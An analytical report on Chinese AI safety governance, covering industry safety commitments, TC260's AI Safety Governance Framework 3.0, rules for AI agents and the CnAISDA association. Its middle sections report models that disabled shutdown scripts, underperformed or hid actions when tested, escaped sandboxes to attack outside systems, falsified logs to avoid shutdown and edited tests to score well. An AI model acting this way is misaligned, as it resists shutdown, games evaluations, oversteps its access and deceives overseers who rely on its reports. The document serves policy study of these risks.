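CAICT presented a revised set of commitments at the World AI Conference that same July. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article in AI Frontiers, called this a second round and said that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from it. It added that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader called the article highly misleading, arguing that the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had naturally not signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

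CAICT's own account shows that both sides misdescribed the document. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, republished that account with the full text in Chinese and English. The document contains seven commitments, written as promises in the same form as the original six, so it is more than a work plan. The closest thing to a plan is CAICT's statement that it would next work with "signing companies" on disclosure and testing.

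But no company appears as a signatory of the revised text. Members of CnAISDA, the new safety association, launched it, and CAICT names Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute for the electronics industry as its co-presenters. DeepSeek is missing, but so are Alibaba and Tencent. The "signing companies" were most likely those that had signed the original commitments, including DeepSeek. CAICT's later report supports this reading, since it gives a number of signatories for the 2024 commitments but no number for the revised version. Unless companies signed a list that was never published, the article had no good reason to single out DeepSeek.

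The reader's claim about DeepSeek's disclosure is harder to confirm. CAICT's report supports the date and the number of companies but does not name them. The reader says DeepSeek "implemented" the commitments and links to CAICT's website as evidence. Even if DeepSeek published an entry there, the entry would show that the company had described its practices, not that it had implemented the commitments.

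The reply does not address the claim about Seoul. A link to one published framework with thresholds from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI would be enough to disprove it, and a reader who objected so strongly to the article had every reason to supply one. DeepSeek's disclosures are not relevant because DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. The article's judgment on the three signatories therefore stands for 2025. Zhipu's failure is the clearest, since it had almost nine months to prepare a framework before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit, so it would be unfair to make much of their missing the deadline, but they had the rest of the year to publish one.

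CAICT's revised text also adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, which includes exchanging experience in assessing risks. The sixth commitment now includes a promise to study how people could misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, which brings the text closer to the concerns behind the Seoul commitments. But the sixth commitment no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the only phrase in the 2024 text that came close to describing loss of control, even though CAICT presented the revision as an addition on frontier risk. The revised version still has no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model.

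### The commitments on AI agents

The AIIA returned to the subject of agents in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed separate safety commitments on them. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* gives the number of companies but not their names or the text of the commitments. The companies may have signed at the alliance's plenary meeting in Beijing on February 3. Industry ministry officials attended that meeting, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards office in China.

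The timing of the pledge suggests some foresight, because over the following weeks OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China, set off a series of official warnings. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team described hidden instructions on web pages that could trick the agent into leaking data. The AIIA responded by collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests. A voluntary pledge could be useful in this way, by getting an industry body to work on a problem before it becomes urgent. But without the text it is unclear whether the companies promised to keep agents within their permissions or merely to manage risk in general. Participation was also narrower than for the original commitments. Only 13 companies took part, so at least nine of the 22 that had signed the original commitments by January did not.

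### The record in late 2026

Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a framework, but publishing one now could still fulfill the rest of its promise. The Seoul text also requires companies to assess the risks of every frontier model before release and to publish information about how they manage those risks, and Zhipu and MiniMax both presented new models late in 2026. SemiAnalysis's October count suggests that Chinese developers still rarely published such information, but little can be inferred about any single signatory from the combined total.

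Western companies have not fully kept the Seoul commitments either. AI Frontiers calls compliance around the world patchy. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the five American developers it assessed had all published frameworks. But it could not establish how far some of them had put theirs into practice, and for others it relied on the companies' survey answers. Outsiders can at least hold a company to a published framework. The nearest Chinese counterpart in 2025 came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which had not signed the Seoul commitments and do not sell a leading chatbot.

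The AIIA commitments are so loose that it is hard to show a company has broken them. Signatories may tell the public about potential risks through a service agreement, and a general warning there would probably satisfy the transparency promise, so SemiAnalysis's count may not show that companies broke it. The testing promise does not require companies to publish results. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks" (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, September 2025). If so, DeepSeek was doing more than the AIIA text requires. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the details of these evaluations.

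In autumn 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced limits on their models' cyberattack skills, which offer a rough test of whether signing safety commitments matters. Tencent and Alibaba had signed the AIIA commitments in 2024. Moonshot was not among the first 17 signatories, but it announced its limits before either of them. If it has not signed since, a company can evidently adopt such a safeguard without a pledge. Tencent and Alibaba also went beyond anything they had signed, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA's require a company to remove a particular skill from a model.

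## Loss of control in the state's risk framework, and what developers took from it

In July 2025 CAICT dropped the words "uncontrollable elements" from its revised industry commitments. Two months later TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, made preventing loss of control a principle of its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024, each more concrete about this danger than the one before. No version is binding on companies, although regulators have begun to write firmer requirements for AI agents. There is little evidence so far that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot has acted on the framework's passages about loss of control. The clearest example of such action is DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat on their tasks, which the company had commercial reasons to do anyway.

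### From a future scenario to reported incidents

The framework was linked to Beijing's diplomacy from the start because TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee sorted risks into three classes, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, such as biased training data. Application risks come from its use, such as deepfake fraud, and derivative risks are indirect effects on society and the environment. TC260 put loss of control in the derivative class, together with job losses and data centers' electricity use.

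The committee wrote that it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and might then compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). These systems did not exist, so a company selling a chatbot in 2024 had little to act on.

In version 2.0, released on September 15, 2025, TC260 kept the scenario and added a sudden "leap" in intelligence before the AI gathers resources and copies itself. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, welcomed the principle in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily reported his view that the framework's aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that it should protect humanity's long-term survival, among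 other things.

The practical measures also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. Under the appendix, developers should build a control system into the critical stages of an AI system so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker in software normally halts a process automatically when it crosses a set limit, while one-click control presumably lets an operator stop it by hand.

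TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on September 14, 2026, describes loss of control partly as something models have already begun to show. Entry 2.1.1(d), on behavior that departs from expectations, covers models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions or outside resources without authorization, and get around security measures. Models may also "actively deceive evaluators", hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 placed this entry among the inherent risks, alongside familiar faults such as made-up answers. It still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, so the framework now treats loss of control as both a product defect and a possible consequence for society.

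A box after the entry gives examples that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favorable result. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 does not name the models or their makers, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control.

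According to TC260, such behavior makes it harder to control a model, to interrupt it and to trust the results of safety tests. The testing problem also affects the companies' own reassurances, because a low score on a test of biological or hacking skills means little if the model held back.

Xi's July 2026 speech seems to have influenced principle 1.5, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". TC260's list of laws, technical monitoring and emergency response repeats his and adds risk warnings. TC260 probably influenced Xi too, since his distinction between inherent and secondary risks matches two of the classes it had used since 2024. Because version 3.0 puts deception and disobedience in the inherent class, the overlap makes it somewhat more likely that Xi had flaws within the models in mind, a reading that Arcesati left open in DigiChina.

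Loss of control is nonetheless only one item in a long list. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and noted that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules until then. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation its first priority and lists other countries' export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. On catastrophic risks in general, it promises to study principles that different parties could agree on. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that deceptive models were far from the regulator's top priority.

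### What a developer would have to do

Entry 2.1.1(d) describes a danger without setting a test, a pass mark or a deadline. To address it, a developer would have to find out whether its model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, whether it obeys a stop command mid-task, and whether it tries to leave its environment. Checking these requires long tests in which the model has tools and some freedom, and such tests cost more than asking it a list of questions.

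In Appendix 1 of version 3.0, TC260 wants companies and regulators to grade a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how many people it reaches, and to match the safeguards to the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades and that each industry is to work out its own detailed rules. An agent that sorts one person's email and one that approves loans for a national bank could therefore get different grades even if they run on the same model.

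TC260's grading differs from the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, which depend on the danger of the model itself. Capability is only one of the three factors in the grading, and the other two depend on how someone deploys the model. The grading therefore suits a bank or a hospital better than a laboratory deciding whether to publish a new model's weights, since the laboratory cannot know all the ways people will use it.

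OhmyNews reports that under Appendix 2, which covers agents, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

These measures limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do, even if nobody knows why it misbehaves. An agent cannot delete a database it has no access to, and a unique identity helps investigators trace what it did. Clearing away leftover processes is the simplest protection against a program that keeps running after its owner thinks it has stopped. But the measures depend on the permissions holding. In the break-ins described in the box, models exploited flaws in the environment to get past such limits, so a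 developer would also have to work on the model itself.

Officials expect companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. An official at a CAC technical center admitted in the same report that regular professional testing was still missing in several areas, including the strength of models' safety guardrails.

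Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. A company that ignores it breaks no rule, but officials could later use it to judge the company's product.

Parts of earlier versions did become standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put it into practice, and those on labeling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Progress was less visible on loss of control. A week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but they did not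 explicitly address frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also judged that the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new obligations for developers.

### Firmer requirements for agents

Regulators moved faster on agents in 2026, after the spread of OpenClaw alarmed them. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group and published a 90-page report on agents. The report covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of the threats are everyday failures, such as leaked data or unauthorized tool use. But TC260 also included limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene, which would matter for loss of control.

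On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. According to The Standard, it identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. It also says users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say. The joint issue matters because a framework from the CAC's standards committee does not commit the industry ministry.

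The policy places more demands on developers than the framework does, but its legal force is limited. The Standard describes the policy's provisions as requirements, while a legal commentary on Mondaq classifies it as a policy document. The commentary suggests that companies' legal risk comes mainly from existing law. If a company gave an agent excessive permissions and the agent then deleted records or moved money, the company could face breach of contract claims, liability for damage or data protection penalties. Because such liability applies after harm has occurred, it gives companies less reason to look for deception that has not yet hurt anyone.

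A mandatory national standard on agent safety would change this. China has begun drafting one, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its contents are not settled, but if the drafters follow TC260's 90-page report, it will probably concentrate on permissions, testing and human intervention. Such a standard would cover much of what Appendix 2 recommends and could make those recommendations binding, but it would not require anyone to test whether a model deceives its evaluators.

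On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, gave the strongest official warning about the models themselves. She called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, and attack real systems outside. OpenAI's agents had done this in July. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had bypassed a sandbox belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Reuters. The Standard does not report that Wang mentioned either case. Her warning came before version 3.0, which suggests that the CAC was already concerned about this behavior when TC260 was finishing the document.

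It is less clear which developers the state wants to restrain. On September 13, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. If officials see escaping models mainly as a foreign threat, the natural response is better network defense, and Chinese developers need to change little about their own models. But the agent policy places duties on developers who operate under Chinese rules, which suggests officials are concerned about domestic models too. Both concerns probably exist within the government, and Chen's ministry does not write AI standards.

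Reuters reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated, and that it differs from those in the West who want to slow or pause development of the strongest models. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI laws, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

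### CAICT's medium-to-low priority

CAICT, which tests developers' models, treats loss of control as less urgent. In a report on AI safety published on November 24, 2025, it ranked risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, a "medium-low priority". It considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they were likely even though the harm was fairly small.

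The ranking is defensible because regulators have limited attention and deal with leaks every week. But it gives heavy weight to likelihood, which lowers the priority of a danger that would be very hard to reverse. A cautious regulator might reasonably spend more on preparing for an unlikely catastrophe than on frequent small accidents, particularly if the preparation takes years.

The evidence also changed in the ten months between CAICT's report and version 3.0. CAICT's method gives high priority to risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems. The incidents in TC260's box might now meet that standard, at least those in which agents broke into real systems. CAICT could answer that it had ranked a different danger. An agent that hacks a server to game a test score is out of control for a few hours, whereas in the AGI scenario humans might never regain control. The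 two official views are therefore compatible only if loss of control means something much narrower in the agent policy than it did in versions 1.0 and 2.0.

CAICT, itself one of the main testers in China, also observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A company that prepares its models for the tests it expects at home would have little reason to put much effort into the behavior in entry 2.1.1(d).

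### What the four developers have made public

Alibaba had a part in the framework before it was published. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, along with research laboratories, universities and government-linked technical bodies. OhmyNews counts 26 institutes, universities and companies behind version 3.0. The official announcement, published by 新华网 as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions industry participants without naming them. Participation lets a company learn early what regulators are thinking and steer the text toward its existing practices. If Alibaba's practices later match the framework, the company may have followed the text or helped write those practices into it.

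The table compares five concerns from the official texts with the four companies' public record. "Unclear" means the evidence does not show whether a company has published anything, so it should not count against the company.

| Concern | Official text | What published work could look like | Public record of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Framework 3.0, entry 2.1.1(d) and box | Tests comparing a model's behavior when it does and does not expect to be watched | Unclear for all four |
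| Shutdown | One-click control in 2.0; box in 3.0 | Tests in which a model could block or ignore a stop command | Unclear for all four |
| Self-replication | Future scenario in 1.0 and 2.0 | Tests of whether a model can copy itself to another machine | Unclear for all four |
| Reward hacking | Box in 3.0, which describes it without using the term | Rates of cheating in training and the methods used against it | DeepSeek: methods to reduce it in agents. Unclear for the others |
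| Human override | Appendix on trustworthy AI in 2.0; principle 1.5 in 3.0; agent policy | Ways to monitor, stop and reverse an agent's actions, with evidence that they work | Zhipu: has acknowledged that it cannot control changes to open weights. Alibaba: an expert's recommendations only. Unclear for DeepSeek and Moonshot |

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It arises because developers train agents partly by trial and error, strengthening whatever behavior scores well on an automatic check. An agent asked to repair a program might edit the test that checks the repair, or write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Agents have more opportunities for this than chatbots because they can open files, run commands and sometimes reach the network.

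AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents in its brief of October 15, 2026, a month after version 3.0 of the framework. DeepSeek probably began the work earlier, since a month is little time to develop and test a training method. Reward hacking is directly relevant to the framework, because an agent that learns to cheat in training may keep cheating once deployed, and the break-ins described in TC260's box were attempts to raise a score. But DeepSeek would want to fix the problem even without the framework, because an agent that edits tests instead of repairing programs is a bad product and training on false scores wastes expensive computing time.

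This may explain why reward hacking is the only row with technical work from any of the four companies. Customers notice when an agent cheats, but they are much less likely to notice when a model hides its abilities from evaluators. A company that looks for such behavior also risks finding something it would not want to disclose. Published work on the other rows would therefore be better evidence of the framework's influence.

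Version 2.0 does not seem to have made DeepSeek more open about safety testing in general. When the company later released its V3.2 model, it left unclear whether it had tested the model for safety, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but objected that a developer has to check for danger before it publishes the weights.

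The evidence for Alibaba is a remark by Yang Xiaofang, a senior agent-security expert at the company. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, she argued that businesses should analyze how their agents behave and manage safety throughout a project instead of reacting to problems. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reported this two months after the agent policy and two months before version 3.0. Her advice fits both documents and shows that at least one expert at Alibaba thinks along the same lines, but it does not establish that the Qwen team tests its models this way.

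When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month later, TC260 noted in version 3.0 that people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models and that a developer cannot repair every copy with an update. It also criticized closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing them.

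Zhipu's admission shows a limit of one-click control, since only the operator can stop a copy that runs on someone else's server. With open weights, the businesses that deploy an agent must therefore take on most of the duty to block it and recover from its mistakes. The developer contributes mainly before release, by training the model not to resist or deceive the people who will run it and by publishing tests that show whether the training worked.

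Moonshot has the most obvious reason to publish something, since its model Kimi K3 got out of a British sandbox. It did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Its October limits on Kimi's cyberattack skills would reduce the damage if an agent escaped again, but outsiders cannot learn from them why K3 got out or whether the newer model still tries to.

Researchers outside the four companies had studied much of this behavior before TC260 wrote version 3.0. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned carrier China Mobile tested ten leading models as agents, in a paper that AI Safety in China described in spring 2026. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when they perceived that they might be shut down. They also found that better reasoning did not reduce misconduct, but changed its form from strategic deception to open rule-breaking that the agents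 justified. A Fudan University team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate.

These findings closely match entry 2.1.1(d), and the drafters of version 3.0 may well have known of them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a tool, built partly on Alibaba's open Qwen models, that monitors agents and tries to explain why they went wrong. So Chinese developers had domestic research to draw on months before the framework came out. Concordia AI nevertheless reported in May 2026 that loss-of-control safety was stagnating but safeguards against misuse were improving.

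## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published the tool for monitoring agents, also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network launched in Paris as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Such a body could speak for China abroad and bring foreign testing methods to Chinese developers. So far CnAISDA has spoken for China on a small scale, but there is no public evidence that it has tested a model, imposed a requirement on a company or changed any company's practices.

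### From a conference panel to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some Chinese experts soon wanted one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panelists welcomed it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Five months later a body with the same Chinese name launched at an official side event of the Paris summit.

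The network's English name, unlike the Chinese one, puts "safety" before "development" and calls it an association. Singer and colleagues suspect that the word order reflects what each audience wanted to hear. Forming a network also spared the government from choosing among domestic bidders. Canada, France and India had likewise joined existing institutions together. The French and Indian announcements did not discuss the possibility that people might struggle to control advanced AI, but the text that CnAISDA shared in Paris refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

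The association's founding text contains six proposals, mostly for governments and the world's safety institutes. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems and for scientific agreement on red lines, but does not mention thresholds. Both versions say the international community should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, an aim that is hard to reconcile with open weights. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the association's main spokesperson, nevertheless defended open models in a newspaper article about the launch. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps others find problems. The founding text asks nothing specific of developers, though it calls for companies, researchers and governments to share more information on safety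 standards.

### Members, money and legal powers

*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the eight founders as Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which like CAICT works under the industry ministry, differs from the other founders in that it has little record in AI and mostly serves industry bodies. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among the safety specialists.

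Besides Zeng, the leaders include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Xue is a policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. AI Frontiers also lists Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei Kai of CAICT. The access that Yao, Xue and Fu have to senior officials is probably the association's greatest asset.

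The association's formal status is much weaker. Fu said at the launch that it had government support, and in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a center at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm this publicly. This support does not give the association authority over anyone, and it is unclear which ministry, if any, directs it. Neither the CAC nor TC260 is among the founders, so the association has no visible tie to the regulator that can stop a chatbot from launching.

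In 2025 outside researchers found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at the association. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, which is slight evidence that the founders did not expect Chinese companies to use it. The association may have hired people since, but the public account of its main known event in 2026 still came from a Tsinghua institute.

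### Two meetings in Shanghai

CnAISDA's first big public event was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, the conference's first plenary focused on safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent scientists who warn about advanced AI, took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in fields such as biological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because of CAICT's role in testing models and writing standards. The association also held panels on technical verification and the risks of AI agents, topics that AI Frontiers thinks were new to many in the audience. These events are the best evidence that the association brings foreign safety debates to a Chinese public. Four months later, however, CAICT described Chinese tests as focused on domestic laws and values.

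On July 18, 2026, the association held a closed evening meeting on frontier models and critical infrastructure at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance lists the delegates' countries but not their employers, so it is unclear whether anyone from UK AISI or CAISI attended. Yao described his team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model". Maturity models usually grade how well an organization manages something, so companies might eventually use this one to assess themselves.

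The participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should play. After 17 months, CnAISDA had not settled its own role. According to Tsinghua's account, CnAISDA will keep working on evaluation and standards and will strengthen its exchanges with foreign institutes, "[r]epresenting China".

### The comparison with UK AISI

| Function | UK AISI | CnAISDA | Who does this work in China |
|---|---|---|---|
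| Staff | More than 100 full-time at its founding | No dedicated staff found in 2025 | The members' own employees |
| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | None found in 2025 | The members fund their own work |
| Access to models before release | Yes, by working with developers | No sign of any | CAICT tests models that companies register; the Shanghai AI Laboratory has no known right of access |
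| Published evaluations | Yes, for some models | None known | The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zeng's institute in Beijing and CAICT, which usually hides the companies' names |
| Safety research | Its own, for instance on how developers can argue that a system is safe | None of its own known | Universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Work with foreign institutes | Yes | Yes, its main function | Several members and other groups |

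The largest gap is in access before release. An evaluator that sees a model early can find a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix it or cancel the launch. Once a model's weights are public, testing can no longer stop it from spreading. Foreign institutes can download open Chinese models after release, but by then they can only report what they find.

UK AISI gets much of its access by working with developers, so a Chinese counterpart would not necessarily need a new law to begin. It would need evaluators, computing power and a few companies willing to cooperate. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the evaluators and computing power. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo calls it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, partly because it trains large models itself. But he finds little public evidence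 that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. It also competes with those companies, which might hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a rival, even one with state backing.

CAICT works more closely with companies. ChinAI reports that CAICT opened its first round of safety assessments for 2026 by inviting companies to register. A company with a worrying model can decline, so the assessments may miss models that an institute would choose as the most dangerous.

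### How far it reaches the developers

None of the eight founders is a company whose models this message is meant to reach. Some unnamed companies sent people to the 2026 seminar, but attending did not commit them to anything.

CnAISDA's most direct link to the developers is CAICT, which collected the industry's safety commitments and presented the revised text at the association's 2025 plenary. The original signatures, however, predate CnAISDA by two months. Concordia AI lists five companies that joined the first 17 signatories with the revision: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of large models. CAICT counted 22 signatories the following January, so Moonshot was almost certainly not among them.

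Tsinghua offers a more informal route to influencing developers. Zhipu came out of the university, and Yao's undergraduate program there has supplied talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. A former student may listen to Yao more readily than to a standards committee. But these ties are older than the association and would exist without it.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, spoke to people in the industry at the 2026 conference and found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. They were largely unconcerned about loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several people told him that American limits on chip sales left laboratories with fewer resources for safety tests. That may be partly true, but companies that want the limits lifted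 also have a reason to say it. Graylin's account rests on conversations with mostly unnamed people, so it cannot show what any particular company does. If it is broadly right, though, CnAISDA's concerns had not reached the developers after a year and a half.

### A start, or a new name for old institutions?

Those who see CnAISDA as a start can point to its political backing. Singer and colleagues describe its launch as a victory for experts who had warned about catastrophic risk for years, and suggest that these experts may have influenced Xi. In April 2025, two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. However, the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's founding institutions. He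 may have heard the same arguments from association members, or reached his view independently. The session suggests that the leadership was taking advice on AI risk, but it is only weak evidence that the advice came from CnAISDA.

A better argument is that the association could grow. UK AISI developed out of an earlier government taskforce, and the association, which has well-connected leaders, might also gain staff and duties later. Triolo goes further, arguing that foreign observers were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute at all. In his view, Beijing is building a distributed system in which Shanghai does much of the technical testing and institutes in the capital work out which risks matter. This describes the division of work fairly, but a distributed system still needs someone who can obtain a model, receive the results and act on them. Triolo himself says that China has yet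 to turn these strengths into a trusted, independent national evaluator.

The skeptical case is that little would change without the association. Its members would still run their tests, and Yao, Xue and Fu would still attend international meetings. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading signatories had made their commitments before it existed. The only losses would be two conference events and an easily recognizable point of contact for foreign governments. These have some value, since a foreign official who wants to discuss frontier risk in China otherwise has to choose among a dozen bodies, but they give developers no reason to change what they do.

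WAICO, the world AI organization that China proposed, has not fully replaced CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance, although by September 2025 Geopolitechs expected it to. CnAISDA held its 2026 meeting two days after WAICO's founding, but in a closed evening session, while WAICO got Xi's speech and the headlines.

CnAISDA is therefore mostly a label, although some of its members do serious work. The government could change this quickly by giving the association a budget and asking two or three developers to submit their next models to it. AI Frontiers said in 2025 that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence that the leadership took frontier risk seriously, but no such role was visible in 2026.

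### Its absence from the dialogue with Washington

Nothing public shows that the association has taken part in the revived talks with the United States, although they would have been an obvious task for an organization designed to represent China on AI safety. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expected the NDRC or the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead the Chinese side, perhaps together with the finance ministry. The first session took place in September within the trade consultations.

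At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. CnAISDA has experts, such as Yao and Zhou, who could discuss those risks with the Americans. People close to the association have also tried to shape the agenda from outside. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian, a deputy head of two Tsinghua institutes that co-hosted the association's 2026 meeting, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises for AI emergencies. In September she argued for the talks in an essay for *Foreign Policy*. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which collected Chinese views on the talks, quoted Xiao and Fu and identified them by their university or former government posts,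 without mentioning CnAISDA.

Other groups keep up much of the unofficial contact. One of Xiao's institutes, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has held 14 dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to the center's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). In October 2026 a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). American restrictions complicate the association's own position. In March 2025 Washington put one of the association's founders, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, which does not forbid conversation but discourages technical collaboration.

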